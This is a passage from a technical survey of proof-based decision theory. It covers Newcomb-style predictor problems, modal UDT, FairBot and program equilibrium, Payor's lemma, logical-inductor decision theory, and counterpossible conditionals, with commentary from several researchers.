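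The three-outcome universe produces no such warning. PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and that action 2 yields 5, and it refutes neither action. The definition therefore gives a clear answer for both, and modal UDT's choice of action 2 counts as optimal. A judge who also assumes that PA is consistent can do slightly better. The agent that checks action 1 first takes it only if PA is inconsistent, so this judge can prove that the agent doesn't take it. The definition then gives the judge no answer for action 1, which shows the gap but still doesn't give the 10 that "return 1" receives.

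## Universes that predict the agent by proof or simulation

In the first Newcomb program, the predictor predicted the agent's action by running the agent's code, which takes as much computation as the agent uses. Gary Drescher, who discusses Newcomb's problem in the book *Good and Real*, described a version with a much weaker predictor. This predictor has only a general understanding of how the agent decides, while the agent can work out every step the predictor takes. This problem is called "agent simulates predictor".

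*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives an exact version, close to a model that Slepnev published in 2011. The predictor P() looks for short proofs in ZFC:

```
def P():
    for each proof of length at most N in ZFC:
        if it proves "A() == 1": return 1
        if it proves "A() == 2": return 2
    return 2

def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else (box1 + box2)
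```

The agent searches through PA proofs of any length, starting with the best outcome and working down. It has far more computing power than the predictor, but the predictor uses stronger axioms, those of ZFC, which prove that PA is sound. The agent takes both boxes.

1. P() checks a finite number of texts and halts, so PA proves what it returns. PA therefore proves either that box 2 is full or that it is empty.
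2. If box 2 is full, PA proves A()=2 → U()=1,001,000. The agent finds this proof while it is still looking for the best outcome, and takes both boxes.
3. If box 2 is empty, PA proves A()=2 → U()=1,000 and A()=1 → U()=0. It doesn't prove a better outcome for either action, so the agent again takes both boxes.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever P() returns. ZFC can carry out this argument in a short proof, because it knows that PA is sound and doesn't need to know which case is real.
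5. If N is large enough for that proof, P() returns 2, box 2 is empty, and the agent gets 1,000.

The program "return 1" gets the million in the same universe, because a proof that it returns 1 takes only a line or two. The agent ends up with 999,000 dollars less because of its extra computing power, even though the predictor made no mistake and the agent was right about the box.

A comment under the post partly defends the agent, arguing that it could be right to take both boxes because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no guarantee that the predictor is reliable. The commenter is still worried that PA proves A()=1 → U()=0 and doesn't prove A()=1 → U()=1,000,000. If the agent merely doubted the predictor, it would be unsure what taking one box leads to, but it has a proof that taking one box yields 0.

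The post also swaps the two searches. Now the agent looks for proofs in ZFC up to length N, and the predictor looks through all proofs in PA. The agent can't retrace the predictor's search, but it can prove a short equivalence:

> A()=1 ↔ □(A()=1)

The implication from right to left holds because PA is sound, which ZFC proves, and the one from left to right holds because the agent's run is finite, so PA can trace it. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor fills box 2 if and only if the agent takes box 2 alone. It finds the natural conditionals, with payoffs of 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, and takes one box. PA proves that it does, so the predictor fills box 2. The losing agent could prove what was in box 2, whereas this one can prove only how the contents depend on its action.

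### Predictors that run out of time

A weak predictor can also use simulation. In the limited predictor problem, it runs the agent for N steps and predicts that the agent will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle does well if N isn't too small. The oracle answers each question in one step, so the agent's run is short, and the predictor, which can also consult the oracle, can simulate all of it.

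For agents without an oracle, success depends on how short a description of N can be. If N is a large random number, it has no description much shorter than its own digits, so the predictor's code is at least about log N bits long. Any proof about the universe has to quote that code, so it is at least as long. An agent that tries all texts up to that length needs more than N steps, and by then the predictor has stopped. Changing the order in which the agent considers outcomes doesn't help, because it can't reach any relevant proof in time.

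If N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents, the relevant proof can be short too. An agent can then succeed if it tracks its own running time and looks for proofs about what follows from returning an action within that time. It chooses both what to return and when to stop, so it makes both parts of the assumption true.

### Nesov's repair

The proof-searching agents described so far have no way of deciding to stop thinking, so the agent in Drescher's problem can't simply decline to work out what the predictor does. Nesov tried to give such agents a way to stop by extending the chicken rule from the agent's own action to the predictor's.

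Nesov first changes the predictor slightly, so that it looks only for a proof that the agent takes one box, and it leaves box 2 empty if it finds none. If the predictor's theory is sound, it never fills box 2 for an agent that takes both boxes. The agent then searches for a proof that the predictor fills box 2, stopping after a small number of steps, M. If it finds one, it takes both boxes. That would make the predictor wrong, which soundness rules out, so the agent finds no such proof. Nesov hopes that the agent can meanwhile prove that the predictor fills box 2 *if* the agent takes one box, and that it acts on this early enough for the predictor to foresee it.

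Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then expect the agent to take both boxes. Wei Dai added that an agent that searches all proofs up to a certain length must find the one that retraces the predictor's run, and that the rule can prevent this only by making the predictor leave the box empty. Nesov replied that M is tiny compared with what the agent could do, and that the agent would decide long before it reached that proof.

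Dai's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the agent would have to know which parts of the universe are opponents whose decisions it should keep unpredictable, and nothing in the text of U() marks them. Nesov agreed that the post didn't contain a complete decision algorithm, and suggested that the agent might make many kinds of facts unpredictable in this way, as long as it could still predict them given its own action. The post leaves this problem open and doesn't prove its main claim, that the agent takes one box and the predictor fills the other.

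### Whether the problem is fair

The agent-simulates-predictor problem isn't extensional, because the payoff depends on how the agent computes its output as well as on the output itself. A program that returns 1 immediately gets the million, but one that returns 1 after a long, opaque calculation gets nothing because the predictor doesn't find a proof in time. Anyone who thinks payoffs in a fair universe should depend only on the agent's output can therefore dismiss the problem as unfair.

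Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs at Carnegie Mellon University, discusses that standard in Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). He thinks most people agree that a decision problem should depend on the agent's behaviour and not on which decision theory it runs, but he doubts that this condition is enough. Fallenstein's evil problems support his doubt because they satisfy the condition but still single out one decision theory.

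The condition may also be too strict. A universe that paid agents for choosing the alphabetically first option would reward a method unrelated to the outcome. Drescher's predictor, however, is trying to find out what the agent will do, and it reacts to the agent's method only because its own resources are limited, as every real predictor's are. A theory that sets aside all such problems as unfair would give no guidance to an agent that other people are trying to predict.

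### Universes that ask what PA can prove

Limited resources are not the only source of trouble. Fallenstein's optimality theorem for modal UDT covers only provably extensional universes. LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, showed that nothing similar holds when the universe predicts the agent by asking what PA proves about it. The counterexample is a pair of very simple universes:

```
def U1():
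    if PA proves "A() == 1": return 10
    return 0

def U2():
    if PA proves "A() == 2": return 10
    return 0
```

The agent "return 1" gets 10 in U1 and the agent "return 2" gets 10 in U2, but no single modal decision theory gets 10 in both. A modal decision theory here means any recipe that, like modal UDT, gets information about the universe only by checking what is provable.

The proof uses the levels introduced earlier. At level 0 every box is true, so the answer to each of the theory's questions is "yes" in both universes, and the theory takes the same action in both. Suppose that action is 1. PA proves a sentence of this kind only if it is true at every level, and in U2 the sentence A()=2 is false at level 0. So PA doesn't prove A()=2, and U2 returns 0 even if the agent returns 2. If the action at level 0 is 2, the agent fails in U1 for the same reason.

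Modal UDT shows what this looks like in practice. If it asks about action 1 first, it gets 10 in U1. In U2 it behaves as follows:

| Level | Does PA prove A()=2? | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | no | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and above | no | 2 | 0 |

At level 2 the agent takes action 2 because A()=2 → U()=10 has so far been vacuously true. From level 3 on, it takes action 2 because the only conditional it can prove is A()=2 → U()=0. It ends up taking the right action but getting no reward, because PA can't prove that the agent takes that action.

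Extra axioms don't help the agent. A question about what is provable with an added axiom is still a question about provability, and the answer at level 0 is still "yes". Giving the predictor the axiom that PA is consistent only moves the problem up a level. The agent then can't distinguish the two universes at levels 0 and 1, so it takes the same action in both at level 1, even though one of the predictors requires a different action.

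A program outside this class can succeed in both universes by reading their text. It finds the number in the line that begins with "if" and returns it, and PA easily proves that it returns that number. But such a program would fail if someone rewrote the universe in another form, and handling such rewrites was one of the main reasons to search for proofs. LaVictoire's result therefore limits agents that know their universe only through what they can prove about it.

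### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, taken from Slepnev, in which better prediction also leads to a worse result. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing.

One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about UDT except that it is a very powerful predictor, and reasons that writing 9 is safe because the agent will foresee it and write 1. The agent does foresee the 9 and proves that writing 1 yields 1, that writing 0 yields 0 and that any higher number yields nothing, so it writes 1.

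Two agents of equal ability would presumably settle on 5 each. Against the human, the agent gets 1 because it can see the human's number. In game theory, a player who commits first and knows that the other will respond in their own best interest is a Stackelberg leader. The human has that position without moving first, because they know roughly how the agent responds and the agent learns their number by simulating them.

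It is hard to say what the agent should have written. If the 9 came from a broken machine that always writes 9, then 1 is the best reply, and an agent that insisted on 5 would get nothing. But the human wrote 9 only because of what they believed about agents like this one. If they had believed that the agent always writes 5, they would have written 5 too. The simulation outputs 9 for both the machine and the human, so an agent that uses only that output can't take into account that the human's number depends on how the agent decides.

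### Cooperation by proof

The same kind of prediction can help both players. Barasz and colleagues study a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe, but one extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect. FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, which is DupocBot's rule with no limit on the proof search. If PA is sound, no opponent can defect against a cooperating FairBot.

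When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the rule, but Löb's theorem determines which occurs. Suppose the two programs have different source code, and let P be "the first cooperates" and Q be "the second cooperates".

1. □Q → P and □P → Q, from the code of the two programs.
2. □(P ∧ Q) → (□P ∧ □Q), because a proof of both gives a proof of each.
3. □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q), from 1 and 2.
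4. P ∧ Q, from 3 by Löb's theorem.

The programs can use different theories, as long as the theories share a part strong enough for this argument. For example, a FairBot that reasons in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one that reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and earn more. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which cooperates if two conditions hold:

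- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA with the axiom that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. PrudentBot needs the stronger theory because FairBot defects when it finds no proof, and PA alone can't prove that a proof doesn't exist.

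Barasz and colleagues prove that something like the reference to a third program is unavoidable. Suppose a modal agent checks only how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from a program that always cooperates, so it has to treat them alike.

PrudentBot is not the best possible player either. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly cautious FairBots that require ever stronger consistency assumptions. Any modal agent that defects against the unconditional defector fails to reach mutual cooperation with every member of the series beyond some level of caution. As in LaVictoire's pair of universes, an opponent that responds to provability can always be built to require something that a given agent's way of deciding doesn't provide.

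### Payor's lemma

Andrew Critch suggested another way to prove cooperation, using a lemma by James Payor:

> If PA ⊢ □(□P → P) → P, then PA ⊢ P.

The proof is much shorter than that of Löb's theorem and needs no self-referring sentence.

1. P → (□P → P), a tautology.
2. □P → □(□P → P), from 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□P → P) → P, the supposition.
4. □P → P, from 2 and 3.
5. □(□P → P), from 4 by D1.
6. P, from 3 and 5.

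The lemma suggests a program that cooperates if PA proves "if it is provable that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". If p means that the program cooperates and q means that its opponent does, the program's formula is p ↔ □(□p → q). Against a copy of itself, q is the same as p, so the lemma immediately implies that both cooperate. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* finds this approach closer to how people think about such games. The proof goes only two worlds deep, while the author's attempt with the original FairBot went four deep.

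*Is there only one FairBot?* points out that Payor's condition and another that Slepnev had used are both equivalent to FairBot's. The proof for Payor's condition is short. If PA proves q, it also proves □p → q. For the other direction, replacing p with □q turns the condition into □(□□q → q). Since □q implies □□q, this yields □(□q → q), and Löb's theorem gives □q. By the uniqueness of fixed points, p is therefore equivalent to □q, which is FairBot's rule. The same argument works for p ↔ □(p → q), the small agent that illustrated "logical causality" earlier. For these programs, looking for a proof that one's own cooperation implies the other's is equivalent to looking for a proof that the other cooperates.

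The post asks whether FairBot is the only modal agent that cooperates with itself, can't be exploited and doesn't refer to third programs. A commenter found that it is, as long as the agent's formula has no box inside another box. With nested boxes, other agents also qualify, such as p ↔ □□q. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the □□q agent, because proving that this agent defects against the unconditional defector requires a stronger consistency axiom than PrudentBot has.

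### Program equilibrium

Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Oesterheld explains in Filan's interview that such equilibria can support almost any division of the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, if the second would defect for good should the first do anything else. So letting programs read each other's source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine how the players divide the gains.

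Oesterheld also stresses that it matters which proof the programs search for. Nothing in FairBot's code marks cooperation as the better result. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" in it would produce a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and two copies of that program would find such a proof by the same argument. Filan compares choosing which proof to search for to choosing which self-fulfilling prophecy to set up.

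Proofs are hard to find for all but simple programs, so Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* uses simulation instead. Its program cooperates immediately with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action. Without the ε chance of cooperating immediately, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With it, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating, and each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation. The chain ends with probability 1, after about 1/ε simulations on average.

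The method doesn't need Löb's theorem, and a program can run its opponent without understanding it. However, the program cooperates with probability ε even against an opponent that always defects, and a smaller ε means longer chains of simulations. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later extended the approach to games with more than two players. They showed that simulation can support the full range of program equilibria if the programs share a source of random numbers, but not without one.

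### Conditional links and unconditional facts

PA proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy, which does no harm because FairBot doesn't evaluate what would happen if it defected. Such a proof can mislead an agent that compares its actions, because by explosion the agent can then prove anything about the results of the actions it doesn't take. Unconditional knowledge of the other player's move causes a different problem. An agent that simulates its predictor proves nothing false or vacuous about box 2, but it then treats the contents as a fixed number, so taking both boxes appears to gain it an extra thousand dollars.

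A conditional such as "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates" avoids both problems. It rules out the outcome in which the agent cooperates alone, and it leaves open what the agent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the agent gets this link, and its counterpart for defection, from the text of the universe. Against FairBot, modal UDT doesn't get it, and the result is surprisingly bad. With the usual payoffs from 0 to 3, and with defection as the first action that modal UDT asks about, the levels are these:

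| Level | Does PA prove that modal UDT cooperates? | FairBot | Modal UDT | Modal UDT's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | cooperates | defects | 3 |
| 1 | no | defects | defects | 1 |
| 2 | no | defects | cooperates | 0 |
| 3 and above | no | defects | cooperates | 0 |

Modal UDT cooperates, FairBot defects, and modal UDT gets 0, the lowest payoff in the game. A program that always cooperates would have received 2, and one that always defects would have received 1. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent does, and PA can't prove that if modal UDT cooperates, there is a proof that it does. The agent therefore can't prove that cooperating yields 2. It can't prove a payoff for defecting either, because defecting yields 3 at level 0 and 1 at level 1. The only conditional it can prove is that cooperating yields 0, so it cooperates. If it searches for proofs about cooperation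 first, it can't prove a payoff for either action, so it cooperates by default and again gets 0.

An agent with a limited search does better here than one with an oracle. Its run is finite, so if it cooperates, PA can prove that it does by tracing the run, and a FairBot that searches all proofs in PA will find that proof and cooperate. The agent can prove that FairBot cooperates if the agent does, and this proof is short because it doesn't trace the run. The agent therefore proves that cooperating yields 2. It can't prove that either action yields 3, because it would then take that action and receive 3, which would require FairBot to cooperate with a defector. So both cooperate.

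## Replacing logical implication with another account of "if I did this"

The chicken rule, the search orders and the extra axioms all keep the sentence A()=a → U()=u and try to stop the agent from proving useless instances of it. Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, argues in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* that spurious proofs are a problem only because researchers replaced a counterfactual "if" with logical implication so that they could reuse ordinary proof systems. Leong finds it impressive how much this substitution achieves and unsurprising that it fails in some cases.

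Philosophers illustrate the difference with the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly right, because we know that somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much stronger claim, since it requires something like a second assassin in waiting. We judge the first sentence by adding a supposition to what we know, and the second by imagining that history had gone differently. Material implication is weaker than either, since a false antecedent is enough to make it true. An agent choosing between five and ten dollars seems to need the "would" kind of conditional.

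Leong infers that almost any other formalism would avoid the five-and-ten problem by default, so avoiding it is weak evidence that a formalism handles counterfactuals well. Leong prefers to start from philosophical argument. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* sketches an informal scheme based on such argument, which Leong hopes someone will formalise.

Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers who developed logical induction, replied that the established decision theories have trouble with the same choice. If an agent that follows EDT is certain that it will take the five, the expected value of taking the ten is undefined. Causal decision theory (CDT), which evaluates actions by what they would cause, does give the ten a value, but only by assuming a physically impossible event. Taylor gives the example of a demon that searches for violations of physics and would destroy the universe if it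 found one. No violation ever happens, so the demon should make no difference, but it distorts CDT's estimates for the actions the agent doesn't take. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than it had first seemed, but still thought it was hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

Philosophers have found the same problem in cases that don't involve programs. According to *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if determinism is true and you had acted otherwise, the laws of nature would have been different. Causal decision theory then recommends denying Newtonian physics, however confident you are that it is true. The paper offers two solutions: admitting impossible worlds, or using rigid designators, terms that pick out the same thing in every world.

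### Suppositions that contradict mathematics

Replacing logical implication with an ordinary counterfactual doesn't help. On the standard theory, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the possible worlds most like ours where its antecedent holds. But a program's output is a mathematical fact, so if A() returns 5, it returns 5 in every possible world. Since there are no worlds in which it returns 10, "if A() had returned 10, U() would have returned 0" is true because it has no counterexample, and the same problem remains.

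A counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is a counterpossible. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and presumably couldn't have been fish. "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be the same" seem to conflict, but both are true on the orthodox theory.

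Other philosophers want some counterpossibles to be false. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, divide worlds into two regions. Classical logic holds in logic-normal worlds, although gold may have atomic number 50 there. Logic itself may fail in anti-logical worlds, where the model assigns a truth value to each formula separately, so a sentence and its negation can both be true. A selection function picks the relevant worlds for each supposition, and a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all of them. The stronger of their two systems requires the function to always pick at least one world, so no counterfactual is true merely because no worlds were picked.

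To apply this to an agent that takes the five, one could treat A()=10 as violating mathematics but not logic. If the selected worlds keep the sentence A()=10 → U()=10, then U() returns 10 in them, because classical logic still applies there. But the logic doesn't determine which mathematical facts the selected worlds should keep, and they could just as well keep U()=5. In Newcomb's problem, the selection function would also have to specify whether the predictor's copy of the agent changes its answer along with the agent, which is the point in dispute. The logic avoids vacuous truth, but whoever supplies the selection function must already know the right counterfactuals.

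Soares and Fallenstein consider counterpossibles necessary for a theory of agents that are part of their environment. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, limits this claim to certain agents. In functional decision theory (FDT), a relative of UDT, an agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output. Kocurek points out that this can mean two things. One is "my algorithm, whichever it is, returns 1", which is possible because I might have had another algorithm. The other is "this particular function returns 1", which is impossible if the function returns 2. In Newcomb's problem, the possible supposition already favours taking one box. Only an agent that is certain which function it runs, and would remain certain under the supposition, needs the impossible one.

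Taylor has suggested that an agent in proof-based decision theory, even though it knows its own source code, could suppose that its code would have been different if it had acted differently. Demski objected that the agent may then end up reasoning about worlds unlike its own. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that the left path always pays 10. To evaluate the right path, it has to imagine a program that goes right in spite of that experience. The most likely world containing such a program might differ from ours in other ways too, and going right might pay 100 there. The agent would then go right in our world, where that pays less than going left.

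Kocurek also answers the worry that supposing the impossible would break the laws of probability. An agent who supposes "P and not P" seems to give both P and "not P" probability 1, though the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes the "not" in the agent's own thinking, which may behave oddly under the supposition, from the theorist's "not", which stays classical and is used to state the laws of probability. Supposing the impossible then amounts to reinterpreting words, and the probabilities still obey the laws. But the agent has to choose among a vast number of reinterpretations, and Kocurek doesn't claim to have a complete theory of how to do so.

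### Conditioning on the action

In probability theory, you suppose something by conditioning on it. An agent that follows EDT compares the expected values E(U | A()=a) for its possible actions. As long as the agent gives each action positive probability, these values match the natural conditionals in the five-and-ten universe and in Newcomb's problem, so it takes the ten in the five-and-ten universe and only box 2 in Newcomb's problem.

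The difficulty is still the action with probability zero. An agent could avoid it if it always stayed a little uncertain about mathematics, including its own output. Logical induction models this uncertainty as a market. Programs called traders buy and sell bets on mathematical sentences, and the price of a bet is the sentence's probability. The prices can be wrong at first, but no efficiently computable trader can exploit them indefinitely.

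Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes what happens to the five-and-ten problem in such a market. The agent faces the choice repeatedly and each time takes the action with the higher conditional expectation. One trader starts with most of the money. It buys conditional bets that set the value of taking the five at, say, 5 and the value of taking the ten at 0. A conditional bet is void if its condition turns out false.

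1. The agent sees that the five has the higher expected value and takes it.
2. The bets about the five were accurate, so the trader loses nothing on them.
3. The bets about the ten are void, because the agent didn't take the ten.
4. The trader still has all its money and makes the same bets in the next round.

No other trader is rich enough to move the prices much, so the false belief about the ten can last forever. The agent never sees what the ten would have paid. Its beliefs are not contradictory, and it has proved nothing by explosion. This supports Taylor against Leong, because the agent can settle on the five without using material implication to evaluate its actions.

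A commenter replied that provability can fix this particular example. If the market obeys propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved, the sentence "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10" has probability 1, and a bet that it takes the ten and gets 0 is worthless. But the market was meant to handle universes where the agent doesn't have time to prove such sentences. Another reader suggested forcing the market to treat every action as at least slightly probable. That doesn't hurt the rich trader either, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the ten.

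### What random exploration repairs and distorts

So one can make the agent explore: with a small probability ε, decided by a pseudorandom calculation that the market can't predict, it ignores its expectations and takes an arbitrary action. Each time it takes the ten, the trader who valued the ten at 0 loses money. In the long run, the agent takes the ten in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds. Garrabrant compares this to the chicken rule, since both make the agent treat every action as possible. But the chicken rule never takes effect if the theory is sound, while exploration makes the agent take bad actions, one of which may be disastrous.

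Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. The agent can now take an action for two reasons, because it looked best or because the random calculation triggered it, and the consequences may differ. For example, a Newcomb-like universe might pay the agent the amount it takes plus, say, 1,000 times the probability that the market gave to its taking the five. The agent would then gain far more from being predicted to take the five than from the extra five dollars it would get by taking the ten.

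| What the agent nearly always does | Usual payoff, roughly | Payoff when it explores the other action, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the five | 1,005 | 1,010 |
| Takes the ten | 10 | 5 |

The market has no advance information about when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same in exploration rounds as in ordinary ones. In either row, taking the ten appears to be worth 5 more, so the agent settles on the ten and gives up nearly 1,000 in every round. The agent has correctly learned the effect of deviating at random, but not what it would get by regularly choosing the five. The same problem arises in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. Random defections don't affect the opponent's prediction, so they earn the agent more, and it learns to defect.

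### Counterfactuals as bets of their own

Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, presented as a report of unfinished work, that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it will accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion from assumptions that both supporters and critics of CDT accept. Once the agent takes into account how it would update on its own act, the probability of a state given the act must equal the probability that the state would result if the agent performed the act.

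Demski regards EDT's refusal to cross his Troll Bridge as a mistake, although the preceding point seems to settle the matter in favour of EDT. He therefore proposes that conditional and counterfactual expectations should agree in fact, without the agent calculating one from the other. Suppose, within the Troll Bridge argument, that the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing drops, but its counterfactual expectation may stay at +10. If so, the agent crosses because crossing looks good, which the troll doesn't punish, and gets +10. The proof that crossing is bad therefore fails, and outside the supposition both expectations can remain at +10.

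The agent still has to learn the right counterfactuals. Demski works through a repeated Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and possibly $10 in the big one. Some traders hold that the contents of the big box don't depend on the choice, and others that they follow it. If the market gives one-boxing a probability of one half before the choice, the two groups value the actions like this:

| What the traders believe | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
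|---|---|---|
| The contents are independent of the choice | 5 | 6 |
| The contents follow the choice | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the agent takes one box and gets 10. The traders who believe that the contents follow the choice were right. But if the market also trades bets on what taking both boxes *would* have paid, these bets remain open after the choice. The traders who believe that the contents are independent of the choice now say 11, since the big box turned out to be full. Nobody can observe what taking both boxes would have paid, so if these traders dominate the market, the price goes to 11 and the others lose the money they bet on 1. The others then gain nothing overall from having been right, and the agent doesn't learn to take one box.

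If the market instead refunds every bet about an action the agent didn't take, the traders who were right keep their winnings, and the agent can learn. But in an ordinary logical inductor, a proof that crossing implies −10 makes a conditional bet on "cross and get 10" worthless, and the Troll Bridge problem returns. Demski wants a new kind of conditional bet that such proofs don't affect. This means giving up the textbook definition of P(A | B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B), even where P(B) isn't zero. Demski also expects that the agent will still need the chicken rule, because refunded bets provide no information about an action that the agent never takes.

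This scheme excludes forced exploration, since an agent that explores at random will eventually press a button that destroys the world. Demski would have the agent experiment only when it thinks the information is worth the risk. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent will try the ten if it thinks the ten might be better, and must then revise its belief about the ten to match the 10 it receives. If it is convinced that the ten is catastrophic, it will never take it and so never find out otherwise. Demski hadn't constructed the new bets, so the proposal only describes what a solution should do.

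### Threatening to do the impossible

In 2023, a LessWrong contributor proposed a decision rule that keeps the material conditional. The agent considers one action a at a time and checks proofs in order of length. If it first finds a proof of A()=a → U()=u, it records u and moves on to the next action. If it first finds a proof of A()≠a, it takes a immediately, and this threat protects the conditional. If it gets through every action this way without taking one, it takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

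The threat keeps the agent from proving that it won't take an action and then deriving a utility for that action by explosion. The agent takes the ten in the five-and-ten universe and one box in Newcomb's problem, because in both cases the natural conditionals have very short proofs.

Nesov replied that this was the chicken rule, which dated from 2011, and the contributor added a note at the top of the post saying the idea wasn't new.

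This version is weaker than Nesov's 2012 guard because the agent stops checking for refutations once it has found any utility. A spurious conditional can still mislead it if the natural one has a much longer proof. The contributor suggested searching a little further, for example another 100 steps, but that isn't enough if the natural proof involves a long computation.

### Replacing the agent inside the universe

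A different proposal removes the agent's proofs about itself, on the grounds that adding uncertainty doesn't cure the underlying fault. For example, a clever professor who imagines slashing the tyres of his own car may reason that he would never do this without a good reason, so in the imagined case it must have been a good idea. That doesn't tell him whether it would be a good idea to slash them here and now.

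The proposal turns the universe into a function that takes an agent as its input, and adds an operation that builds a modified agent. The modified agent returns a chosen action in one particular situation and otherwise behaves like the original. The original agent then looks for proofs of the form:

> U(the agent modified to return 5) = x, and U(the agent modified to return 10) = y

In the five-and-ten universe, the agent easily proves that x is 5 and y is 10, and takes the ten. Löb's theorem can't interfere, because what the original agent returns no longer affects whether the sentence is true. The modified agents are practically constants, and it doesn't matter which proof the search finds first. The agent also takes only one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs whatever agent the universe receives as its input. If the predictor has its own translation of the agent, the modification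 doesn't change that translation, just as substituting constants for visible calls doesn't, and the agent takes both boxes.

One reader objected that this was essentially CDT, since modifying the agent works like setting a variable by intervention in a causal model. The method might therefore fail in the cases UDT was meant to handle, such as the absent-minded driver, who must make the same decision at two exits without knowing which one he has reached. The author replied that the aim was only to make very simple decisions work for an agent that reasons about itself, and planned an extension to cover UDT.

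The author also concedes that the method can do badly in games between programs. Suppose the other player cooperates only if the agent's cooperation is what makes it cooperate. A modified agent that cooperates unconditionally doesn't meet this condition. The original agent therefore finds that the other player defects in every case it considers, so it defects too. The method fails here because it treats choosing an action as the same thing as having committed to it in advance, while this opponent responds to the two differently.

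An intervention also needs a definite place to act, which is easy to find when the supposition concerns a program's final output but harder when it concerns a mathematical fact that the agent can work out itself. A comment under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes a 2023 draft by Martín Soto on this point. In his example, a predictor is trying to determine what an agent would do if a certain odd digit of π were even. The predictor can run the agent and tell it that the digit is even, but the agent may calculate the digit and discover that this is false. The predictor would then have to falsify that part of the agent's calculation too, and Soto sees no principled way to identify that part.

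### Giving up a derivability condition

One can also keep the decision rule and change the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer holds. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) does this for logics of knowledge and belief, where the box means "the agent believes" instead of "PA proves". The standard logic of belief includes the axiom that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction. An agent that believes this axiom and can form self-referential sentences is like a theory that proves its own consistency, so the standard logic is inconsistent for such agents.

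Ahrenbach keeps D1 and D2 but drops D3, □P → □□P, which on this reading means that whenever the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach replaces D3 with a weaker principle: if the agent believes P, its beliefs are consistent with its knowing P. A still weaker alternative requires only that what the agent knows be consistent with its knowing P. The fifth line of the proof of Löb's theorem uses D3, and the rest of the proof doesn't follow without that line.

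The spurious derivation for the five-taking agent fails for the same reason, but this doesn't make the agent take the ten. Its formula is p ↔ □p, where p means that it takes the five, and Löb's theorem showed that p must be true. Without the theorem, the formula can hold whether p is true or false, so the logic no longer determines what the agent does. Explosion also remains, because these logics contain all of classical propositional logic. An agent that believes A()≠10 for some other reason still believes every conditional about what would happen if it took the ten. The natural conditionals in the five-and-ten universe and in Newcomb's problem are unaffected, because they can be derived from the code without using □.

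An agent that gives up Löb's theorem also loses the usual proof that two FairBots cooperate. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with the new logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copies of the program based on Payor's lemma would still cooperate, because the proof of that lemma uses only D1 and D2. But dropping D3 isn't an option for an agent that searches for proofs in PA. D3 is a theorem about PA, so it stays true even if the agent leaves it out of its axioms.

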